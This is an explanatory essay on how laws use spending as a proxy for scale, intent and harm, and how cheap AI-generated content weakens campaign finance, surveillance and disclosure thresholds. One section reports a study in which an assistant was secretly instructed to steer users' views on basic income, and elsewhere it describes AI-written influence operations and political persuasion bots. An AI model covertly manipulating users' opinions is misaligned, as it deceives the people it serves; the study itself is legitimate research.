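# Rules that use spending as a proxy for harm, and how cheap AI production affects them

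## How laws use cost as a stand-in for scale, intent and harm

Many laws attach a duty to an amount of money, or to something that costs money, as an easily measured proxy for what legislators care about. For example, a campaign finance statute may require reports from anyone who spends more than a set sum on political advertising, because its drafters worry about hidden influence over voters. The condition that makes the duty apply, often a number, is the trigger. The proxy works as long as the cost and the concern rise and fall together. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, has put that connection in doubt by sharply lowering some costs while leaving others roughly unchanged.

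At least four bodies of law use cost as a stand-in for scale, intent or harm, in different ways. Under US campaign finance law, many duties begin at a dollar threshold. Robocall rules apply to automatic diallers and artificial voices, which let callers avoid paying people to talk. Legislators wrote spam laws because email had already made mass mailing almost free. AI laws in the European Union and some American states identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, which developers have to buy.

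### Why legislators measure money

Spending is more practical to measure than harm. It can be counted in units, and payments leave invoices and bank records that an auditor can check years later. A sponsor knows the price of an advertising campaign before it starts, but nobody can say how many voters it misled until afterwards, and usually not even then. A legislator who wants disclosure before an election therefore cannot wait for proof of harm. Officials can also apply a dollar figure without judging what a message says, which is an advantage in countries whose constitutions protect speech.

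Legislators who regulate spending to prevent harm have to infer one from the other. Most often, they use the amount a group spent to estimate how many people it reached, because reaching more people costs more. If a leaflet costs a dollar to print and post, a group that spent $50,000 distributed about 50,000 leaflets, and a group that spent $50 distributed about 50.

Laws also use cost to infer intent. Few people spend a large sum on a whim, so a large expense is evidence of planning and seriousness. Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court reasoned this way about police work in *United States v. Jones* (2012). He argued that before satellite tracking, following a car for four weeks took so many agents that only an unusually important investigation could justify it. The inference is weaker than it looks because it also depends on the spender's wealth. A $10,000 donation that takes one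 donor a year to save can be trivial to a richer one.

Cost can also indicate capacity for harm, because some dangerous things are expensive to build. AI training thresholds rest on this reasoning, since more computation has generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage. The thresholds do not depend on audience or motive, so a developer with good intentions and no users can still cross them.

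When production gets cheaper, high spending still suggests large scale, and if anything a larger scale than before. But low spending no longer reliably indicates that someone reached few people, had no serious intent or built nothing dangerous. Legislators who set a spending threshold rely on that inference for everyone they exempt.

### Explicit and implicit triggers

A dollar figure in a statute is an explicit trigger that anyone can read and a legislature can amend. Cost can also restrain an activity without a statute. When something is so expensive that hardly anyone does it, legislators have little reason to write a rule. "Implicit trigger" is a slightly loose name for this, since no legal duty exists. The activity becomes a legal problem only once it becomes cheap, and the price at which lawmakers would have acted is not written down anywhere.

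A current example is reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to work out how it functions without the original designs. Copyright and trade secret law broadly permit it, but Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that this tolerance always depended on the work being difficult. Copying a product's functions took experts a long time, which gave innovators a head start that no statute had granted. AI coding agents, which often cost $20 a month or less, now do much of this work for novices. The statutes' practical effect has therefore shifted in favour of reverse engineers, although their wording is the same and no legislature chose the shift.

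Harry Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) gave the general account nearly two decades earlier. It builds on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that law is only one of the things that restrain people by making conduct difficult or expensive. Markets, social norms, and physical and technical barriers do so too. Surden calls the physical and technical barriers structural constraints. People create some of these deliberately, such as by putting up a fence or encrypting a file. Others, which he calls *latent* structural constraints, are by-products of the state of technology that make some conduct too expensive to happen often. Every implicit trigger depends on a latent constraint.

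One of Surden's examples is the court file, which can run to thousands of pages and may contain a person's social security number or bank details. When courts kept these records only on paper, a stranger had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read until something turned up. Someone could do this once, but nobody could do it routinely to large numbers of people, so the details were fairly safe even though the files were public. Searchable electronic records removed that protection by removing the labour. Surden argues similarly that in 2007 the expense of sequencing stopped people from secretly reading a stranger's DNA for signs of disease.

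The jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined a right by the duties of other people, so a right against intrusion means that others have a duty not to intrude. Surden argues that when high cost makes everybody refrain, people enjoy something that works like a right. A technology that removes the cost then has the same effect as a repeal, without a vote. Surden calls this a rights-shift. People who want a new statute at that point can present it as continuing an old protection, which is easier to win support for than a novel right.

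Policymakers tend to miss such protections because, while the unwanted conduct stays rare, nobody asks what keeps it rare. Surden concludes that the absence of a privacy law does not prove that society decided to leave an interest unprotected, but neither does it prove that society decided to protect it. Legislators may have been relying on cost to limit the activity, never thought about the matter, or been content to see the activity spread. Surden accepts that whether an interest deserves protection is a separate question of policy, so a legislator can use his framework to find candidates for a rule and still decide against writing one.

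A second difficulty is that Surden describes structural constraints as close to binary: the barrier either stops the conduct or does nothing. That fits a locked computer system better than a price, because prices fall by degrees and how far they fall makes a great difference.

### The price of following a car

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) measures how far the cost of surveillance has fallen. It starts from the *Jones* case, in which police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches and seizures. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device. Five justices, in two concurring opinions, thought the long tracking was itself the intrusion. Alito, who wrote one of those opinions,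 observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." He gave no cost figures, and Bankston and Soltani set out to supply them.

They priced a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent at $50 an hour, including benefits and availability pay, and a car at about $5 an hour. Covert pursuit takes five cars, which surround the target so that one of them always has a clear road to follow. With a radio beeper, a 1980s technology, two agents in one car can follow the target from a distance. Two agents spend an hour installing a GPS device and another hour removing it, and the service costs about $40 a month. Tracking through a phone company requires no agents in the field, so the only cost is the company's fee, which they took from a 2009 price list. The last column of the table divides the cost of five-car pursuit by the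 cost of each method.

| Method | Agents needed | Cost for 28 days | Five-car pursuit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-car covert pursuit | Five, at all hours | $184,800 | – |
| Radio beeper | Two, at all hours | $70,760 | 2.6 times as much |
| GPS device | Two, for two hours | $240 | 770 times as much |
| Phone tracking, T-Mobile | None in the field | $2,800 | 66 times as much |
| Phone tracking, AT&T | None in the field | $800 | 231 times as much |
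| Phone tracking, Sprint | None in the field | $30 | 6,160 times as much |

The beeper and the GPS device seem similar, but they had very different effects on the cost of surveillance. Agents using a beeper still had to be on duty for as long as they watched the target. GPS removed those hours, which made up nearly the whole cost. It is therefore useful to ask which component of the cost a new technology removes and how large that component was.

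Bankston and Soltani also worked out what the difference meant for scale. At the time of the *Jones* ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following 3,000 people around the clock with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents even if they worked without a break, and the bureau had 13,785. If agents worked the fifty-hour week that Bankston and Soltani assume in pricing their time, it would have taken about 50,000.

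From these numbers they derived a rule of thumb that if a new technique costs no more than a tenth as much as surveillance without it, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Fourth Amendment should apply. GPS tracking easily meets that test and beeper tracking does not, which matches how the Supreme Court had treated the two. Unlike a spending threshold, which applies once spending rises far enough, this rule triggers legal protection once the cost of surveillance falls far enough.

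Bankston and Soltani answer the objection that their rule punishes the police for becoming efficient by saying that efficiency is welcome, but a radical and sudden growth in power needs a legal check. The tenfold threshold is harder to defend, and they admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline is a bigger problem. Because the rule compares a technique with the previous generation of technology, two successive inventions could each cut the cost fivefold, and together twenty-five-fold, without either one crossing the threshold. They offered the test as a supplement to existing doctrine, and it is not robust enough to do much more.

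The Supreme Court has since widened the protection of location data on grounds other than cost. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the majority held that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's location history from Google after a credit union robbery, though the data covered only about two hours. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the majority based its decision on how precise and revealing such records are. Alito, who had made the argument from cost in *Jones*, dissented, in part because the period was so short.

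Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of acquiring location data but not the cost of analyzing it, which AI lowers. The omission hardly matters for one suspect but matters enormously for a whole population. Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and was writing during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, so he had a stake in the argument. David Bader, a computer scientist outside the company, made much the same point in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), saying that profiling millions of people used to be "computationally impractical."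 The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that existing law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Critics at Just Security, a site on national security law, answered that this assurance depends on a definition of mass surveillance that excludes purchased data. If the critics are right, such data used to be protected mostly by how tedious it was to read.

### A model of a spending threshold

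The arithmetic behind both kinds of trigger is short. Let S be what a sender spends, F the fixed cost of getting started (software, equipment, a consultant's fee) and c the marginal cost, meaning the cost of making and sending one more message. The number of messages is then

N = (S − F) / c

Suppose a law requires anyone who spends more than T dollars on political messages to register. A sender can spend up to T without registering, which buys about T/c messages when F is small. If T is $10,000 and the marginal cost c is $1, the sender can send about 10,000 messages without registering. If c falls to one cent, the sender can send about a million, so the exemption grows a hundredfold without any change to the statute.

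Fixed costs matter less here than the cost per message. A sender with $10,000 to spend and $4,000 in fixed costs can send 6,000 messages at a dollar each, or 600,000 at a cent each. Removing the fixed costs would raise either number by two thirds, while cutting the cost per message from a dollar to a cent multiplies the number of messages by a hundred.

The formula also applies to surveillance, with targets in place of messages. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, $1 million would pay to follow five people by car for 28 days, or 4,166 people by GPS for the same period.

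It would be a mistake, however, to read a fall in the price of *writing* a message as an equal fall in c. Marginal cost has three parts. Production cost is the cost of making the text, image, recording or video. Delivery cost is the cost of carrying the finished message to a recipient, such as postage or a telephone charge. Exposure cost is the cost of getting a person to notice it, which for most advertisers means paying for placement. Writing these as p, d and e:

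c = p + d + e

Suppose a message costs $1, with $0.80 going to production and $0.20 to delivery and exposure together. If AI cuts the production cost 800-fold, to $0.001, the marginal cost c falls about fivefold, to $0.201. Under the $10,000 threshold, the sender can then send about 49,750 messages instead of 10,000. Even if production were free, the number could not pass 50,000, because delivery and exposure would still cost $0.20 per message.

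The outcome therefore depends on how much of the original cost was production. If delivery and exposure together cost only a fiftieth of a cent per message, AI cuts the marginal cost from $0.8002 to $0.0012, and the sender can afford about 667 times as many messages on the same budget. If production was only five cents of each dollar, as it might be where airtime takes up most of the budget, AI can cut the total by at most 5 per cent, and the threshold works about as well as before. These amounts are illustrative, and measured prices differ widely between media.

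The model makes two questionable simplifications. It treats c as constant, but the price of attention may rise as more senders compete for it. It also uses N to count messages rather than the people who read them or change their minds because of them.

### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

A rule that relies on a proxy can be under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases it was meant to catch. At one cent a message, for example, a sender can reach 900,000 inboxes for $9,000 without meeting the $10,000 trigger. A rule can also be over-inclusive, meaning that it catches cases it was meant to leave alone. Surden's example is the speed limit. A limit of 65 miles an hour is a fair proxy for safe driving, but many people drive safely at 67, and the law forbids it anyway because a number is easy to enforce.

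A legislature could address under-inclusion by lowering the spending threshold. To catch a sender at 10,000 messages after the cost per message, c, has fallen to $0.201, it would have to cut the threshold from $10,000 to $2,010. At one cent a message, the threshold would have to fall to $100. But costs do not fall for everyone at once. A neighbourhood association that still prints and posts its letters at a dollar each would reach the first of these lower thresholds after 2,010 letters and the second after 100. The lower the legislature sets the threshold to keep up with the senders who have the lowest costs, the more it burdens people who use expensive methods to reach few people.

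Implicit triggers are over-inclusive too, but this is easier to overlook because no official turns anyone away. The effort of writing used to limit how much mail legislators, courts and journals received. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that AI has removed that limit. Institutions from newspapers to courts now receive more text than their staff can read, and the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions for a time in 2023. Schneier and Sanders also write that the old limit kept out people who could not afford help. Scientists whose first language is not English had to pay for help with their papers or go without, and most citizens, unlike the wealthy, could not hire someone to turn their views into persuasive letters.

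A legislator who rebuilt the lost barrier would shut these people out again. Surden advises constraining as little as possible by identifying which cost the technology has lowered, working out which unwanted conduct that cost used to hold back, and writing a rule against that conduct alone. In letters to legislators, Schneier and Sanders object to a lobbyist passing off many machine-written letters as the opinions of separate people. A rule against that would not affect a citizen who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about the buses.

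## Which costs AI has lowered and which remain

AI has greatly lowered the cost of producing a message (p in the formula c = p + d + e), to cents or less for text. Delivery (d) was already cheap in most digital media before generative AI, and there is little sign that AI has made it cheaper to get people's attention (exposure, e). In the best-documented case, exposure makes up nearly the whole cost of persuading someone.

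### Production

Some of the first careful estimates concerned influence operations, covert campaigns to sway opinion, often through fake accounts. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) calculated what Russian operators paid people to write short social media posts. Press reports put wages at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of about $0.44 a post. A large language model, an AI system that writes text, could produce a post for $0.0006 to $0.024 at the prices of the time. An operator who spent $10,000 setting up a model would recover the money after about 23,300 posts.

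Musser doubted that many operators would let a model post unattended, because too much of its output was unusable. The more realistic plan was for a person to review the drafts and discard the bad ones. Let w be the reviewer's hourly wage, L the number of posts that person could write in an hour, α the number of times faster reviewing is than writing, I the cost of running the model for one draft and u the share of drafts that are usable. Each usable post then costs

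(w / αL + I) / u

Suppose reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing a post, and half the drafts are usable. If writing a post by hand costs $0.44 in wages (w/L) and generating a draft costs $0.01 (I), a usable post costs about $0.20, about 90 per cent of it wages. Musser estimated that a model would start to save money once roughly a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent. That is a large saving, but much smaller than the roughly 98 per cent difference between $0.44 and $0.01.

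These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because some senders have dropped the reviewer. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells AI texting to political campaigns, said its bots answer voters within 30 seconds in any language (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*), which leaves hardly any time for a person to check the reply. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, spent about $0.05 per conversation on running the model. By comparison, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid members of the public £12 an hour to argue with strangers by text. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which comes to about £2.80 in wages, not counting any time spent waiting for a partner.

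Synthetic voice and video have reached voters too. In 2024, New Hampshire residents received calls imitating President Biden's voice. According to Deseret News (2026), official advertisements made wholly or mostly with AI began appearing in the Texas Senate race in January 2026. Ken Paxton paid for a 40-second clip of his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, and Cornyn replied in March with an AI video of Paxton. Scenes like these would once have required lookalike actors and a film crew.

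Production cost also includes paying for skill, and this part has changed more since 2023 than Musser's model could show. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight paid hours, but the AI moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. It also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In fundraising for Save the Children, a charity the firm had worked for over seven years, AI persuaded people to give an average of about 15 pence more out of a £1 bonus than the firm's canvassers did.

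This advantage seems to come mainly from how much the AI could write and how quickly, though some of what it wrote was wrong. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached for eight hours. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did.

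Skilled persuasion does not require the largest models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, shifted opinion by about 6 points. The researchers then had it draft at least 12 replies at every turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect to about 9 points, as much as a leading commercial model of 2024 achieved. The second model was a modified version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a commercial model, which made the method more expensive than using the small model alone.

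### Delivery

Musser left delivery out of the calculation and warned that some operators may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding channels than on writing. But delivering ordinary digital messages became cheap before generative AI existed. Washingtonian's *why are annoying political texts out of control* (2024) cites an estimate that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone in the country. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, after the midterm elections, so chatbots can hardly have caused that volume. Josh Justice, who runs a texting platform called Peerly, told Javaid that the market took off in 2020, when candidates struggled to reach voters in person.

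AI does replace people in one part of political texting, answering voters who reply. This saving is in production, since a text message costs the same to deliver whoever wrote it.

The cost of physical delivery has changed least. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in 2025, 703 volunteers sent voters 36,868 postcards, about 52 each, according to the Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025). A language model could have drafted all of them in minutes, but the postage would have been the same.

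### Exposure

A delivered message has no effect if nobody reads it. Most research on AI persuasion avoids this problem by paying people to take part. Chen and colleagues asked what it would cost to persuade a voter if the persuader also had to find one willing to listen.

The researchers began with two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 people. In the first, some participants chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that "illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition at state colleges." Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case from his own experience, and a control group watched something unrelated. The researchers chose the video because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to college and benefits, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points and the video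 by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. Neither difference was statistically significant. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI made no difference.

Because three minutes is longer than most political advertisements, the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered the same tuition policy, transgender people's access to restrooms, and one conservative position, opposition to a $15 minimum wage. Chatbots and advertisements again persuaded nearly the same share of people. The advertisements did slightly better on the finer five-point scale, by 0.059 points.

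The cost of a persuaded voter follows from a simple division:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure / share of exposed people who change their minds

Chen and colleagues based their cost estimate for ordinary campaigning on YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals put the price at about $50 per 1,000 viewings during the 2024 election, or $0.05 each. The first experiment suggested a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points, but its participants had to watch and knew they should pay attention. The researchers therefore assumed that a real-world advertisement would be only 1 per cent as effective, with an effect of 0.05 percentage points. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

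The study priced three ways of finding people to talk to chatbots. It ran one set of advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting users to a conversation, and then a second set offering a $1 reward. The third price came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. In each case, the study assumed that a conversation would have the full 5-point effect.

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
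|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

A conversation with someone recruited through ordinary Meta advertisements cost $3.68, of which $3.63 went to finding a willing person and $0.05 to running the model. Even a free model would have lowered the cost per persuaded voter only from $74 to about $73. A more persuasive model could lower it further, since doubling the share of listeners who are persuaded would halve the cost to $37.

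A better chatbot may have been possible even then. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on methods from door-to-door canvassing, such as building rapport and listening actively. In the larger British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions in the style of deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic conversations, worked worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, and were 27 per cent more persuasive than that simple instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive, depending on the model, than a 200-word message written by the same model. But a conversation takes far more of the recipient's time.

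Recruitment was also hard to scale. The Meta advertisement with the $1 reward reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed minds. Those figures are probably optimistic, since people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 changed minds.

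The ranking in the table is much less secure than the finding about exposure. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would carry over to real advertising, and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would reduce the cost of ordinary campaigning from $100 to about $7 per persuaded voter. They did not discount the chatbot's effect, even for conversations in which a user sent a single message, although they noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific. If only 14 per cent of the chatbot's effect carried over, its cost would rise from $74 to about $526 per persuaded voter. So the study does not show that chatbots are cheaper. The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because it refers to someone who changed their answer to a question about tuition, which is easier to bring about than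 a changed vote.

Under any of these assumptions, though, a campaign that recruits people through advertising spends nearly all its money on reaching them. A rule that counts advertising spending would therefore still capture most of the cost of this kind of AI persuasion, but it would capture much less if the persuader could reach people without paying to do so.

### Persuasion outside the survey

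Two ways of doing that are sending unsolicited texts and owning a chatbot that people already use. Large trials tested both in 2026.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that April, a group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided and invite them to question a virtual assistant that favoured the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). That is about 0.9 per cent, close to the rate Chen and colleagues got from Meta with a dollar on offer. Another firm, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, roughly one per hundred texts.

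These companies sell AI texting, and nobody has published a controlled test of whether the conversations changed votes. Taylor won by a wide margin, so it is hard to attribute the win to any one tactic. Human campaigners can also reach this scale. In the 2025 race for the same court, the Working Families Party counted more than 25,605 one-to-one conversations at doors and by phone. A year later, the AI campaign started fewer than half as many in less than three weeks. The AI could have handled many more, but too few voters replied.

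An AI company has a stronger position, because its users start the conversations themselves and adding a sentence costs it almost nothing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this position helps with persuasion. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

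Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views differ), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. For a hypothetical referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated an effect of 1 percentage point from covert persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and 21 points from the open conversation.

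The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income, although the topic touches on jobs and money and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the app, which raised the share to 60 per cent. Over the whole period, the assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Other political subjects would probably have offered fewer openings, since elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

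The argument's rarity explains only part of the weak result. Among people who encountered it, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and those who encountered it more often did not shift their views further. This is probably because a passing remark persuades less than a discussion. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Users of the modified assistant also rated it as more biased than users of the unmodified one did, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

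A company could push harder than this, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it, and Velez and colleagues note that even a small shift can matter in a close election. But pushing harder makes detection more likely, and users who catch a company manipulating them may leave. A company that already has an audience takes this risk instead of paying to reach one, and the risk is not recorded as spending.

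### Tailored writing as a sign of effort

Legislators also use cost to infer intent, so cheap production can matter even when exposure stays expensive. A carefully tailored letter used to show that the writer had made some effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that such signals can work when the effort is easier or more worthwhile for capable people than for others, because making the effort then shows who is capable. The signal no longer separates the two groups once anyone can produce it without effort.

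In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert measured this loss on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 people. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes proposals for paying members at the click of a button.

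The study measured tailoring by having a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job and understood its purpose. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was a near copy of another by the same person. The study measured effort by how long an applicant took from first clicking on the job to applying.

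Before ChatGPT, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. In the months after March 2024, the same difference helped as much as a cut of about $15. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their proposals also wrote more tailored ones, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job if hired. When applicants used the site's AI tool, higher scores went with less time spent, and for applications in general the score no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the work.

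Galdin and Silbert then modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages would fall by 5 per cent. The combined benefit to workers and employers would fall by only 1 per cent, so most of the harm comes from work going to less able workers. In the real market of 2024, employers still gave tailored proposals some weight, so the actual effect was probably smaller then.

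Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, yet that effort was informative. Even a very small effort can separate serious senders from the rest, as long as each message requires it. AI reduces that effort, which weakens careful writing as evidence of commitment for anyone who relies on it, including a legislator's staff who treat an individual letter as more sincere than a form letter. Money spent on placement remains better evidence of intent because the sender still has to pay.

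### What is still scarce

The average job on Freelancer.com drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that the number an employer actually considered rose only from about 12 to about 17. Each application became less than half as likely to win. Other things changed on the site in those years, but the pattern is what one would expect when the supply of text grows faster than the time people have to read it.

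Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texts also worked until campaigns overused them. She doubts that AI can make texts effective again when people already hate them. If she is right, campaigns that send more texts make it more expensive for one another to reach voters.

Trusted accounts also remain scarce, because even a model that can write a thousand posts cannot give a new account years of history or a circle of friends. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their AI competed against human strangers and may have no advantage over someone the reader already knows. They also expect platforms to tighten checks on who can send messages, which may keep a persuasive system from reaching its intended audience.

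Phone numbers and email addresses acquire reputations in much the same way. Recipients and spam filters can block a number or address with a bad record, however good the next message is, and the sender then has to start again with a new one.

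## Spending triggers in United States campaign finance law

Most disclosure duties in US federal campaign finance law begin at a dollar amount. For online speech, the amount usually matters less than whether someone paid a platform to show the message to people. AI has done little to lower the cost of paid placement, so it does little to weaken the duties that depend on it. AI causes more trouble with unpaid posting, which the law deliberately leaves unregulated. The law dates from a time when one unpaid person could make only so many posts, and AI lets one person make far more.

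### The dollar thresholds

The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, which Congress has amended several times, governs elections for president and Congress. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which has six seats, interprets and enforces it. Four of the act's triggers depend on how much someone spends.

| Trigger | Amount | Whom it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political committee status | More than $1,000 raised or spent in a calendar year | Groups | Register, appoint a treasurer, keep records and file regular reports |
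| Independent expenditure report | More than $250 in a calendar year | Anyone other than a political committee | Report the spending and the candidate it supports or opposes |
| Electioneering communication report | More than $10,000 in a calendar year | Anyone who pays for certain radio or television advertisements | Report within 24 hours |
| Itemised disbursement | More than $200 to one payee in a calendar year, or in an election cycle for a candidate's committee | Political committees | Name the payee and give the date, amount and purpose |

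Only money raised or spent to influence federal elections counts toward the $1,000 that makes a group a political committee. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court limited political committees to groups that a candidate controls or whose major purpose is electing or defeating candidates. A gardening club that spends $1,500 on advertisements for a candidate therefore does not have to register, but it must report the spending.

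Congress set the $1,000 threshold in 1971 and has never raised it, so inflation has cut its value to about an eighth of what it was. Cheap AI-generated text has the opposite effect, because $1,000 now pays for far more posts than it did when people had to write them.

An independent expenditure is spending on a message that expressly urges people to elect or defeat a particular candidate, made without coordinating with a candidate or party. Spenders must report large sums sooner. Someone who spends at least $10,000 has 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before the vote, someone who spends at least $1,000 has 24 hours. If the spender coordinates with a candidate, the law generally treats the spending as a contribution, which is subject to limits. A message that criticises a candidate's record without urging a vote usually does not count as an independent expenditure, however much it costs.

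Electioneering communications are radio and television advertisements that refer to a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. In a congressional race, the advertisement must also be able to reach at least 50,000 people in the state or district. A group must report its spending on these advertisements once it exceeds $10,000, so for congressional races Congress has already combined a spending trigger with an audience test. Cheap production affects this trigger directly because production costs count toward the total. The FEC (2006) lists studio rental, staff salaries, recording media and talent among these costs. A group that spends $7,000 on airtime and $4,000 on a film crew has to report. If it replaces the crew with a $50 AI tool, its total falls to $7,050 and it no longer has to. This makes no difference for a large campaign, since its airtime alone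 will exceed $10,000.

The electioneering trigger covers broadcast, cable and satellite, but not the internet. The Campaign Legal Center's *Campaign Finance Regulations Must Address Influencers and Streaming Platforms to Protect Voters* argues that the rules for streaming services are unclear more generally. If the same advertisement ran on ABC and Hulu, only the ABC viewers could count on learning who paid for it.

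Another important category, public communication, has no dollar threshold. In 2002, Congress defined it to include broadcasting, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and "any other form of general public political advertising." This classification helps determine whether a message needs a disclaimer saying who paid for it and whether the rules on coordination apply. Mailings and telephone banks qualify if they involve more than 500 similar letters or calls within 30 days.

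### The internet rule of 2006

The FEC at first excluded the internet from its definition of "public communication". In 2004, a federal court held in *Shays v. Federal Election Commission* that some online messages clearly were general public political advertising, and left the FEC to decide which. The agency received more than 800 comments on its proposal, most asking for little or no regulation. In 2006 it adopted a narrow rule that counted an online message as a public communication only if someone paid to place it on another person's website.

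The FEC justified this line mainly by cost. Most people could afford to post something online but not to buy airtime. But when someone bought space on another person's website, "the expense of that advertising sets it apart" from other uses of the internet. The *Chicago Tribune*'s website, for example, charged $5,000 a week for a header advertisement and $20,000 for a block on its home page.

The FEC also reasoned that speakers who use the media on Congress's list ordinarily have to pay an owner each time for access to the public, while a person's own website is more like a soapbox in a public square. It added that people have to look for a website, whereas a television advertisement reaches anyone who has the set on. The agency also had no record of internet activity posing a significant danger of corruption.

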